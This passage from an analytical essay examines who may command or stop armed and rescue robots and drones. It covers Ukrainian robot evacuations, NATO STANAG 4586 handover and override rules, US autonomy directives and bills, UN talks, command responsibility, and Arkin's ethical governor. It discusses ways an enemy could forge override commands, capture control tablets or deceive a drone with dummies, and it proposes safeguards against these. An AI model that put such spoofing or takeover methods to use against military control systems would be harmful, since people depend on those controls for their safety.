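Robots can also evacuate soldiers from units other than their own. In February 2026 a battalion of the 72nd Mechanized Brigade said its robot crew had evacuated nine wounded soldiers from adjacent units, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground drone evacuates 9 wounded soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026). In another case, a different brigade's robot fell into a snow-covered crater on its way to a casualty, and a mortar crew stationed nearby pushed it out.

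These vehicles have also carried civilians. On 25 April 2026, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps sent a robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman because Russian drones made an ordinary evacuation impossible. The robot carried a blanket painted with the words "Grandma, get on!", according to Military Times' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers* (2026).

The robot's owners decided to send it and kept control of it, so neither the woman nor the nine soldiers commanded the robot that collected them. Another unit can therefore get a robot by persuading the people who run it, much as troops without a JTAC have to persuade a pilot. These rescues show that helping outsiders is useful, but they don't test whether software could decide which outsiders to help.

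Euromaidan Press' *This Ukrainian 344-kg armored capsule keeps wounded soldier in constant contact* describes a new robot built by Robotized Complexes that gives the passenger a little control. The casualty rides in an armoured capsule, where he can talk to the operator throughout the journey and open an emergency exit himself. Like the Marine's wave-off, the exit lets an untrained person escape a danger the operator may not have noticed, without letting him drive.

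### Why rescue is easier to allow than a strike

A false call for supplies does much less harm than a false call for a strike. A supply vehicle can also turn back at almost any point before it arrives, so its commanding unit has most of the journey to object.

It also helps that the caller is usually at the destination. The vehicle can use its cameras to view the caller before it lands or stops. The caller also shares the danger if the vehicle comes down in the wrong place, whereas a strike is aimed at someone other than the person requesting it.

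But evacuation by robot can endanger the casualty. A member of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, quoted in Militarnyi's *Ground Robotic System of Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade Saves Wounded Infantryman*, called robots "a last resort" for when nobody has a safer way to reach the wounded. A robot that loses its link can strand its passenger in the open. A robot company commander in another brigade told Small Wars Journal that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through operator error and one to a drone. He did not say how many of those missions involved carrying wounded soldiers.

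### Diversion, ambush and capture

A vehicle helping one unit is unavailable to others. Near Pokrovsk in February 2026, a robot took six hours to evacuate two wounded paratroopers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* (2026). If a neighbouring unit had borrowed the robot for a similar trip, a casualty in the robot's own brigade might have waited six hours for it to return.

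Diverting a loaded vehicle is worse than diverting an empty one. In the 2022 test, the Black Hawk put down its sling load before collecting the casualty. In a battle, that load might be ammunition that a third unit is waiting for, and the caller will not know this. The software could weigh the two needs only if the people who loaded the vehicle had recorded how urgent the delivery was. Aurora's patent application includes "mission urgency" among the data its software can use, but for planning the flight rather than choosing between callers. It should be much easier for an outside requester to redirect an empty vehicle, and the software should ask the commanding unit before it drops cargo meant for another unit.

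An ambush is hard to detect from the air. The Huey's sensors checked for wires, slopes and objects on the ground, and a landing zone with a machine gun hidden behind a wall could pass all those checks. The caller may be able to warn the vehicle, unless the caller is the enemy or a prisoner. Sending an uncrewed vehicle limits the loss on the way in, but soldiers have to leave cover to load a casualty, who is then on board for the return journey. An explosive drone hit the robot near Pokrovsk directly, but the robot still got both men out.

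The enemy could also capture the tablet. Osterhaus told the Baltimore Post-Examiner, in *Marines, Aurora demonstrate fully autonomous 'Huey'*, that if the operator were incapacitated, someone else could pick up the tablet and "figure it out on the fly". That would help an enemy as much as it would help another Marine, unless the tablet checked who was using it.

An enemy could also use a captured vehicle to attack its base, because the vehicle may be able to return there on its own. AACUS was meant to return to base after a delivery, and in the 2022 test the controller on the ground launched the Black Hawk once the dummy was on board. An enemy who lured in such a helicopter could fill it with explosives and send it back. The base could have vehicles returning from unverified callers land some distance away, and inspect them before anyone came close. This would delay treatment for a real casualty,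 but a cabin camera would shorten the check, and so might a health monitor like the one in the Black Hawk test, which sent the dummy's simulated condition to medics during the flight.

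## The NATO drone standard: passing control between units and allies

Sikorsky suggested that one operator could send off a Black Hawk and another could take command when it arrived. This requires two control stations that can operate the same aircraft. NATO has a standard for this, STANAG 4586 (a STANAG is a standardization agreement between member countries). It specifies the messages that pass between a control station and an uncrewed aircraft, so that one army's station can operate another army's drone.

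NATO countries had bought their drones separately, and most types worked only with their own control stations and data links. At the standard's upper levels, the person using the drone may belong to a unit "other than the organic unit responsible for the UAV". This quotation and the rules described here come from NATO's draft of the third edition. NATO (2017) has since published a newer edition, so some of the rules may have changed.

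### Five levels of access

The standard divides access to a drone into five levels of interoperability.

| Level | What the other station gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor data, indirectly | The allied headquarters forwards the drone's video to the patrol's battalion |
| 2 | Sensor data, directly from the aircraft | The battalion receives the video straight from the drone |
| 3 | Control of the payload, such as a camera | The battalion turns the camera towards the ridge |
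| 4 | Control of the aircraft in flight | The battalion flies the drone to the ridge |
| 5 | Control of launch and recovery | A crew at an ally's airfield lands the drone |

In the third edition, a higher level does not include the lower ones. A station with level 4 can fly the drone but can't steer its camera unless it also has level 3. Full control requires levels 3, 4 and 5. Levels 3 to 5 can also be limited to monitoring, which lets an ally follow what the drone is doing without commanding it.

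Besides steering the drone, a Level 4 operator can deliberately end its flight and erase its encryption keys. To end the flight, the operator must send the command twice, once to arm the system and once to carry it out. An owner that grants Level 4 only so that an ally can move the drone a few kilometres hands over these powers too.

### Lending the camera but not the missile

Levels 2 and 3 apply to each payload separately. The allied headquarters could therefore let the patrol's battalion steer the camera while its own crew flies the drone and keeps control of the missiles.

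But weapons also count as payloads, and the draft puts weapons commands at level 3. An agreement that gives an ally "level 3 access" could therefore be read to include weapons unless it names the payload. The draft also leaves unclear how easily two armies could share a weapon. It includes a common command for managing weapons and other releasable stores, but elsewhere it tells manufacturers to use their own messages for weapons delivery because no common format exists yet.

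Even camera access can give an ally more influence than the owner intended. The draft puts camera and laser commands in the same message. A laser can mark a target for a guided bomb, so an ally who controls both could help another aircraft attack something that the drone's owner would not. A flight mode called "slave to sensor" presumably makes the aircraft follow wherever its sensor points. If the owner's crew left the drone in that mode, whoever steers the camera might also steer the aircraft.

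### A handover step by step

Suppose the allied headquarters agrees to let the patrol's battalion fly the drone for an hour, and the battalion has a compatible control station.

1. **Request.** The battalion's station sends an authorisation request. It identifies the aircraft and the level, and specifies whether the battalion wants control or only monitoring. To fly the drone and steer its camera, the station sends one request for each. If the battalion doesn't know which drones are available, it can broadcast a request to all of them.
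2. **Authorisation.** Software on the drone or in its ground equipment replies. The reply lists the access the battalion may have separately from the access it has now. If the headquarters is still flying the drone, the software must refuse an ordinary request for control.
3. **Transfer.** The headquarters gives up control with a message set to "relinquish/handoff". Some drones have only one directional data link, which makes the switch harder because the drone can't point it at both stations. The draft has extra messages to coordinate this, and the battalion's request can include an instruction to wait for them.
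4. **Confirmation.** The drone's reply shows that the battalion now has control. Other stations on the network can read these replies, so the headquarters can check who is flying its drone. The network doesn't guarantee that a message will arrive, but the sender can ask for an acknowledgement.

If the data link fails, the drone follows "rules of safety" that an operator chose when planning the mission, such as flying a set route home. The operator also decides beforehand how much priority to give safety over finishing the mission. For an armed drone, that plan should cover what happens to an attack already under way.

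The standard is less clear about who may take over a drone that has lost its controller. A station keeps control until it gives up control, another station overrides it, or the first station "breaks the connection". The rule does not specify whether a jammed link counts as a broken connection. If it does, a second authorised station could take over with an ordinary request, which could help an ally who is close to the drone when headquarters is out of reach. If it doesn't, the ally would have to use an override.

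### Taking control by override

A station can take control of a drone from another station without that station's consent. This kind of override displaces another operator, whereas the overrides discussed earlier replace what the machine would otherwise do. To take control, the station must set its request to "override" and ask for the same function that the other station controls. Under the rule for requests, it succeeds only if the other station is not asserting an override itself.

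The rule includes no test of rank, nationality or danger. NATO wrote the standard to be independent of its members' operating procedures, so members have to decide who may use an override and when.

A bad decision about who may use an override could lock the owner out of its own drone. If an ally takes control by override and keeps asserting it, the owner can't use an override to take the drone back. The rule for the drone's replies is slightly different, and appears to let any authorised override succeed. In that case, the two stations could keep taking the drone from each other, possibly during an attack. The safest choice would be to let only the commanding unit's station use an override.

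Payloads have an extra safeguard, since whoever is flying the drone can take back a camera or weapon just by requesting it. An owner who keeps level 4 can therefore lend the camera to the battalion and recall it if a convoy elsewhere needs protection. This is a good way to help an ally because a mistake is easy to reverse.

An enemy would want the power to override even more than an ally would. Every station has an identity number that starts with a code for its country, but the number doesn't prove that the sender is genuine. It doesn't show that the sender has permission either, because the draft's list includes codes for Russia and Belarus, which were in NATO's Partnership for Peace. Messages can carry a checksum, a total that helps detect transmission errors, but a forger can calculate that too. The draft refers users who need encryption to separate NATO work. Protection against a false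 override therefore has to come from encryption and credentials like those used to identify isolated troops.

### What belonging to a coalition settles

Two allies may still be unable to share a drone, because countries can adopt the standard "in whole or in part". NATO also warns that compliance "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability, since the standard covers neither operators' training nor the procedures for sharing aircraft. A new type of drone may also need its own translation software, which engineers may have to install and test in each ally's control station. These preparations aren't practical once a patrol is under fire.

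Encryption can also stop the handover. If the drone's army has not shared keys or agreed on a way to exchange them, a compatible station may receive a signal it cannot decrypt.

Coalition members may also have different rules for using force. Suppose the patrol's army may attack anyone it has identified as an enemy fighter, while the drone's army may fire only to stop an attack. The patrol sees armed men moving into position but not yet shooting. If the battalion had control of the drone's missiles, it could fire under its own rules and break those of the drone's army. The software would still hand over control, because the request doesn't identify whose rules apply.

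Countries can restrict their forces in other ways, such as by barring them from operating near a particular border. The draft supports some of these limits. An operator can draw a zone with three to sixteen corners, set its altitude limits and times, and forbid the drone to enter it or collect data there. But the standard zone types do not include one where the drone must not fire. A manufacturer could add one, though allied stations might not recognise it.

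The restrictions could also disappear during a handover. The control station gives each zone a number so that an operator can later change or delete it. A borrower with level 4 could presumably delete the owner's zones, perhaps without knowing why they were there. The owner should store its national restrictions somewhere the borrower can't edit, and have the drone reject commands that break them. If the patrol's army has stricter rules, its operators must follow those as well.

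Video can be sensitive too. A drone filming an ambush may also reveal its owner's special forces in the next valley. The draft's format for tasking messages can record which countries may receive information, but someone has to make that decision before the patrol can use the video.

### Choosing weapons from the ground

The US military's research agency, DARPA, once planned to give people on the ground much more control over an aircraft's weapons. Its $82 million Persistent Close Air Support programme was meant to let a JTAC, the person trained to direct air attacks, choose a munition and decide when to use it, even if the aircraft had no pilot on board. DARPA planned to demonstrate this on an A-10 that could fly with or without a pilot, and then transfer the technology to a future uncrewed aircraft called the MQ-X.

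After the MQ-X was cancelled, DARPA dropped the plan for an optionally piloted aircraft and tested the system on crewed aircraft instead. The JTAC entered the standard attack briefing on a tablet and sent it to the aircraft. Software on board added sensor and weapons data, could recommend a weapon, and returned the plan to the JTAC for confirmation. Both the JTAC and the crew could see video of the target, and the JTAC's tablet showed the weapon's likely damage radius and a countdown to its release. The system also gave JTACs level 3 control, which let them steer the aircraft's sensors.

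In a Marine Corps exercise on 27 March 2015, troops used a tablet to send a target's position to an MV-22 Osprey, a crewed transport aircraft. The Osprey fired a missile without a live warhead from about 7 kilometres away and hit the target directly. The process took four minutes, compared with 30 or more using voice radio and paper maps. A-10s flew 50 test sorties from April to June. Ten included live fire, and the attacks took no more than six minutes.

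These tests showed that better equipment can make the normal procedure much faster. If a JTAC can get an attack in four minutes, fewer requests will need an emergency exception. But the users were trained, had the right tablets, and took part in arranged exercises, so we can't infer much from the results about how a frightened patrol leader with an ordinary radio would fare.

If the aircraft's data link had been working, shared video might also have shown the JTAC at Kunduz that the gunship's crew had chosen the wrong building. But a faster system leaves less time to notice a mistake, and four minutes is enough only if the JTAC and the crew use that time to ask questions.

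Because the aircraft had a crew on board, DARPA also never tested the hardest part of its original plan. A pilot could still look at the target and object to the JTAC's choice. Without a crew, someone in the aircraft's commanding unit would have had to make that check remotely, or the designers would have had to decide when the software should refuse.

More recent work has concentrated on letting pilots direct uncrewed aircraft from their own cockpits. In October 2025, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris had the pilot of an F-22 fighter use a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet, over Nevada. A fighter pilot may be able to reach a drone when its ground station can't. But the companies had chosen the pilot and equipped the F-22 beforehand, so the pilot had delegated access, like the Marine with the tablet at Quantico.

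### The requester nobody planned for

A planned handover could have solved much of the patrol's problem. Before the operation, the two armies could have registered the battalion's control station, exchanged keys, and agreed that the battalion could watch the drone's video at any time and steer its camera when the drone was free. The patrol might also have carried a station, since NATO's guidance for the fourth edition covers portable equipment. With access to the camera, the patrol could have looked behind the ridge without an emergency exception.

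But the patrol in the opening example has only a radio, so it can't send an authorisation request in the standard's format. Its voice call has no effect on the drone's software unless the designers have provided for voice calls. Even a patrol with the right equipment would need to be on the list of authorised stations.

The authorisation request is also a poor way to ask for help. It has fields for the aircraft, the payload and the level of access, but none for who is in danger or how soon they need help. The patrol may just want the drone's crew to look behind the ridge, and its situation would be worse if it had to control the drone while under fire.

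The draft has a separate format for tasks that commanders send to a drone's control station. Each task must include a priority between 0 and 999, but the requester's identity is optional. A commanding unit that wants to know who requested each task should make that field compulsory. The format still depends on the ordinary command network, which the patrol has lost.

The gap is even bigger for stop requests. Before a station has an authorised connection, it can exchange only a few kinds of message, mainly to identify drones and data links and find out what they can do. It can't send a command to hold fire. An allied unit that sees the drone aiming at friendly troops would have to gain control of the drone or its weapon before it could stop the attack, and might have to override the current operator to do so. During a normal air attack, the same unit could call "abort" on the radio.

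Anyone adapting the standard for armed drones should therefore add a stop message that works without a transfer of control. A registered ally could then pause an attack, much as a registered hospital might. Callers without a compatible station would still depend on the drone recognising a spoken request.

Planned handover is still the better option when armies can identify likely requesters in advance, because they can test the equipment, train the operators and settle disagreements about the use of force before an emergency. An emergency exception is for people the armies did not identify, and it should give them much less control. The drone can observe for them, relay their call or pause an attack without letting them fly it or fire its weapons.

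## Rules for autonomous weapons: who may give commands and who answers for them

An emergency exception for outsiders would have to fit the existing rules for armed machines. For American weapons, the main public rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers in some detail what a weapon's own commanders and operators must be able to do, but does not address requests from anyone else.

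Any provision of the 2023 text may already have changed, because President Trump's June 2026 memorandum required an update by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the risks to troops and allies if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

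### Commanders, operators and everyone else

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The requirement does identify whose judgment counts, though it doesn't oblige a person to approve each shot. A stranded patrol leader is not the drone's commander and would have trouble qualifying as an operator, because the armed services must certify that operators are trained in the system's capabilities and doctrine.

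A weapon must also complete each engagement within a time frame, area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. An answer from the patrol would not be enough for the drone to continue.

The first version of the directive, from 2012, required safeguards against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". This broader wording covers an enemy who fakes a cease-fire call without taking control of the drone. A drone that can receive outside calls therefore needs testing against forged ones.

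Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its communications link could also attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule for this. It lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, and the duty to end an engagement or seek operator input still applies. With the link down, nobody can give that input, so a drone must end the engagement if it can't stay within its limits, but may continue if it can.

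### Where an outside request would fit

Suppose the drone in the opening example is American and is attacking a house when the patrol leader calls to say that children are inside. Its designers could program it to treat the call as a sign that the attack no longer matches the commander's intent. The drone would then break off or ask its operator, as the directive already requires in that situation. The patrol leader needs no authority for this, because the call only supplies a fact. But the directive doesn't require designers to provide for such calls, and a designer worried about interference might block them.

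A request to fire fits the directive much less well. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. If the patrol leader picks a house that nobody in the commanding unit has considered, a strike on it appears to meet that definition, even if the house is full of enemy fighters.

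The drone's commander might avoid this by approving some attacks in advance, such as attacks on anyone firing at friendly troops inside a marked area, and letting the patrol's call indicate which one applies. The commander has less room to do this with a semi-autonomous weapon, because its operator can select a specific target, such as a particular tank formation, but not a general class of targets.

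An exception would often need approval from senior Pentagon officials as well. Three of them must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Letting people outside the chain of command influence attacks could change all four. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but only when one of a few senior officials asks, so the waiver would not help a patrol under fire.

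Neither the directive nor the 2026 memorandum expressly permits or forbids a machine to act on a request from outside its chain of command. The lack of a ban does not amount to permission, because senior officials approve a weapon with a particular design and purpose, and commanders in the field must use it consistently with its design, testing, training and approval. An unreviewed exception for such requests would fall outside all four.

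The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms. A supply helicopter wouldn't violate the directive by responding to a request from someone outside its chain of command, but other orders still determine who may use the helicopter.

Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, say the White House memorandum places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This order is aimed mainly at suppliers, but a privately owned hospital is also a company, so a system that let the hospital pause an attack would probably need explicit government approval.

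### Bills that would draw the line more sharply

Senator Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in June. The bill would come close to forbidding strikes requested by anyone outside the chain of command. A "designated commander" would have to review any use of force against targets nobody had previously authorised, and would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. The bill would also restore the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

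The lost-communications rule would not matter if the drone's own link still worked, because the drone could then ask the designated commander. But the bill defines that person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Under a literal reading, that could be a general who oversees thousands of machines and has never heard of the patrol. The bill would be more useful if it named an officer who is on duty and can watch the drone's video.

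Senator Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is looser. Commanders or operators would have to be able to intervene in or end the use of force, but only "when appropriate given system design". Weapons would record target data, decision logic and operators' actions. Neither bill requires a record of what outsiders asked for. Investigators would want that record after a strike like the one on the Kunduz hospital, including the calls that the machine did not act on.

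The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in the draft defence policy act it finished on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, making it harder for a future defence secretary to drop. It would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, though the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

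### The UN talks

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that countries must ensure accountability, including by operating such weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Another is that anyone developing a new weapon should consider safeguards against hacking and false data.

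The draft text that government experts have since worked on uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word preferred by countries that want stricter rules. The phrase doesn't specify whose judgement is meant. A government could argue that the patrol leader has the most context-appropriate judgement because he can see the house. But he has no control over the drone, and the phrase requires both. The drone's commander has control but may know nothing about the house. An exception for requests to fire would have to combine the patrol leader's judgement with the commander's control, for instance by giving the commander time to question the patrol.

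The treaty's members met from 16 November 2026 to consider what *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future agreement. On 21 November, a day later than planned, they pledged further discussions to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

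Accounts differ on who was mainly to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to both Russian and American opposition. A new international rule on outside requests is unlikely before 2028, so armies that want one before then will have to write their own.

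### Who could be responsible after a strike

Suppose the drone hits a house at the patrol leader's request, and the people inside turn out to be villagers. At least five parties could be responsible under existing law.

| Who | What could make them responsible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol leader | Knowingly asking for an unlawful attack | An honest mistake is rarely a crime |
| Drone's commander | Ordering an unlawful attack, or failing to prevent subordinates' crimes | May not have known about the request |
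| Operator | Firing, or letting the drone fire, despite signs that the attack was unlawful | May have had only seconds, or no working link |
| Designer | Supplying defective software or hiding a known danger | Government approval may protect the company |
| State that owns the drone | Unlawful acts by its armed forces | Victims may find no court that will hear them |

The patrol leader's lack of authority is not a complete defence. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person can be guilty of a war crime if they order, solicit or induce it, and soliciting requires no rank. But the person generally has to act with intent and knowledge, so honest belief is a strong protection. German prosecutors closed the case against Colonel Klein because they accepted that he had expected to hit only insurgents.

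If the drone has an operator, that person can't excuse an unlawful attack by saying that the patrol leader ordered it. The patrol leader is outside the operator's chain of command, and the defence of superior orders is narrow even when a superior gave the order.

Designers of military equipment are hard to hold liable in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash argued that the escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. If Pentagon officials approve a rule for handling requests from outside the chain of command and the software follows it, the responsibility may therefore lie mostly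 with the officials.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their instructions or act at someone else's request. But if it lent the drone to the patrol's army, and that army took complete control of it for its own operation, the army's state could become responsible for the strike. A shared camera or a single radio call would be far too little to shift responsibility this way. Even without taking control, the patrol's state could share responsibility if it knowingly helped the state operating the drone carry out an unlawful attack.

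### Command responsibility

Commanders can be criminally liable for crimes they didn't order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors have to prove that a commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The standard of knowledge varies between courts.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked out the test of effective control in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. The accused must have had the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, whatever their formal title, and even substantial influence is not enough without that ability. Zejnil Delalić had coordinated forces in the area and had influence there, but the judges acquitted him because he didn't have command over the camp.

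By this test, the patrol leader doesn't have effective control over the drone's crew. He can ask them to fire, and perhaps tell them to abort, but he can't discipline them or give them standing orders. The commander of the drone's unit can do both. The doctrine therefore applies within the chain of command, while an outside requester's liability falls under the rules on soliciting a crime.

Command responsibility works poorly when no crew is involved, because it depends on a crime by a subordinate, and software can't form a criminal intent or stand trial. If the drone accepts a forged call and kills villagers, the commander may have had no subordinate's crime to prevent. Prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own conduct, such as whether he sent out a drone knowing that it obeyed forged calls. Such gaps are part of why Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate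 response to concerns about accountability.

Even so, the test is a good guide to designing an exception. A notification gives the commander knowledge, and an override gives him the ability to act on it. If the drone reports at 2.00 that it has accepted the patrol's request and will fire at 2.03, a commander who reads the message and does nothing has made a decision he can fairly be asked to explain. If the message arrives at 2.04, he can explain only why he sent the drone with that rule. A commander shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by choosing late notifications, and a standard that covers what he should have known helps prevent this.

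The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed requiring people to explicitly accept responsibility before a weapon can fire, which would settle some of these questions in advance.

### Should people answer for intervening?

Most debate about accountability concerns machine mistakes that nobody stops. The legal scholars Jensen and Sharp consider the reverse case and argue that people should answer for unjustified interventions in an autonomous weapon's actions.

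A person who overrides an autonomous weapon can make a lawful attack unlawful by redirecting it, or cause deaths by halting a machine that was protecting troops. If investigators examine only the machine's errors, people may override it carelessly because nobody will ask them why. In 1967, someone posing as the district chief at Ninh Thuan stopped an air strike, and a convoy suffered as a result. A friendly officer who stopped the strike on a whim would have done as much damage.

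The argument applies most easily to operators and commanders, who have authority over the machine, training in its use and a duty to explain themselves. Whether it also applies to an outsider who makes a request depends on how the machine handles that request. If a drone must pause whenever a registered hospital phones, the caller has in effect intervened. If the drone weighs the call along with other evidence, the caller is more like a witness, and the people who wrote the drone's rules have more of the responsibility.

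Outside requesters also answer to different authorities. An army can discipline its own soldier for a reckless call, but it has to ask an ally to discipline the ally's soldier. A civilian doctor is not subject to military discipline. An enemy impostor is the hardest to deter, because armies have long treated false radio messages as a lawful ruse. Using one to get civilians killed would still be a crime. Liability would therefore fall mainly on honest callers who gave their real names.

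It could also discourage calls that people ought to make. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 30% chance that the men a drone is about to attack are friendly. If wrongly letting the attack go ahead would do ten times as much harm as wrongly pausing it, he should call whenever that chance is above 1 in 11, so he clearly should here. But about 70% of such calls will be mistaken, and if he expects an investigation after each mistake, he may keep quiet.

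A stop request should therefore count as unjustified only if the caller knew it was false or had no real basis for it. A request to fire should have to meet a much higher standard, with the caller explaining what they saw, who was in danger and how they knew. In the 2015 hospital strike, staff at headquarters questioned the gunship's crew instead of telling them to hold fire. Making people answer for every mistaken halt would give staff in that position another reason to hesitate.

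Kelly's bill contains a better model for honest mistakes. It would create a central system for reporting incidents and near misses, based where practicable on aviation safety reporting. Pilots can often report their own errors in aviation without punishment. The bill would also protect operators from reprisal for raising concerns about a weapon's reliability. Congress could extend that protection to anyone who makes a stop request in good faith, including allies and civilians.

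### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A machine might also prevent some unlawful attacks by refusing to carry them out. In a 2021 article in the *Fordham International Law Journal*, Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard suggest that a future machine might refuse an order that was manifestly unlawful or broke its army's rules of engagement. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error.

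Countries have different rules on when their soldiers may disobey orders. An American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order. German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. If allies share a drone, someone has to choose which country's standard its software will follow.

The comparison with an anti-stall system is weaker than it looks. A stall depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air, which a sensor can measure, but lawfulness is a judgment. Commanders have to compare the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage, which may depend on plans that are missing from the machine's data. Anti-stall systems can also fail badly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor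 on each plane.

Current AI models can discuss the law of war competently. The harder problem is getting the facts right while an enemy tries to deceive the machine. If fighters learn that a drone won't fire when it detects children, they may show it pictures or dummies of children. A wrong refusal can also leave friendly troops to die, and the machine can't be held responsible for that or for a wrong attack.

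A drone can more easily refuse a request to fire when the request comes from outside its chain of command. It has no duty to obey an outsider, so it can refuse because it is uncertain, without determining that the strike would be illegal.

A request to stop an attack creates the harder conflict, because it may give the machine a reason to disobey its own commander. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its manual on the law of war also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on what the attackers learn, and people outside the chain of command, such as a doctor with a phone, can supply that information.

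The most practical way for an autonomous weapon to refuse an order is to pause, as it could when a registered hospital triggers a halt, and let a person decide whether to resume. The machine would check the facts, while someone who can answer for the legal decision would make it. In the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, such a machine would only have needed to compare its target with the hospital's coordinates, which requires no understanding of the law of war.

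## Proposed designs: overrides, orders given in advance and separate permissions

If a machine can refuse to fire, its designers have to decide who may stop it and who may make it fire anyway. The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on this problem for the US Army Research Office. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor", software that tells an armed robot's users what they will be responsible for and requires them to accept that responsibility before the mission starts.

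A separate program, the ethical governor, checks each possible attack against prohibitions from the law of war and obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. So if nobody has told the robot to attack a certain kind of target, it holds fire even when an attack would be lawful.

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, require every rule to come with a short description and a detailed one for the advisor software to display. Before the mission, the advisor shows the operator each obligation in plain words. The operator ticks off each one, reads any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name to accept responsibility. People therefore write the robot's reasons for refusing before it sets off, so it can't explain a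 danger that none of them thought of.

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports a survey in which 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the result is a poor guide to what soldiers under fire would want.

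### Forbidding fire and permitting it

An operator can override the governor in either direction, but the design makes it much harder to permit fire than to forbid it.

| | Forbidding fire | Permitting fire the robot has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | The operator alone | Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior |
| Justification | None needed beforehand | The operator reads why the robot refused and ticks off each rule to set aside |
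| Record | None specified | A log of the override |
| Who hears about it | Nobody specified | Higher authorities immediately, plus military lawyers and international authorities |

The two people must send separate codes in the right order to permit fire, and neither code may come from the robot. The software then repeats its warning before the operator can shoot. In *Ethical Robots* (Communications of the ACM), Arkin compared the other override to "a big red button" and hoped the message to lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

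Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to leave out the override that permits fire, so that the robot could err only by not firing. They kept it as an option because the philosopher Michael Walzer had argued that an "imminent catastrophe" might justify breaking the laws of war. A more ordinary reason to keep it is that the governor could be wrong. If it mistakes a barn for a mosque, troops taking fire from the barn need someone who can override it.

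Two approvals are a good safeguard only if the approvers know different things. In the 2015 hospital strike, the ground commander ordered the attack and the aircraft commander consented, but neither learned what the other could see. A superior who watches the same video as the operator, and hears the same summary, may repeat the operator's mistake.

The lack of a record for stops is also a weakness. An operator must be able to halt an attack instantly, but the software could log the halt without delaying it and prompt the operator for a reason afterwards. This would help investigators tell a sensible stop from a careless one.

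The design also combines both overrides in a single formula. Let G be 1 if the governor permits fire and 0 if it doesn't, and let O be 1 if the operator has given an override. The robot can fire when exactly one of them is 1:

G XOR O.

If the governor permits fire and the operator overrides it, the permission and override variables are both 1 and the robot can't fire. If the governor refuses and the operator overrides the refusal, only the override variable, O, is 1 and the robot can fire.

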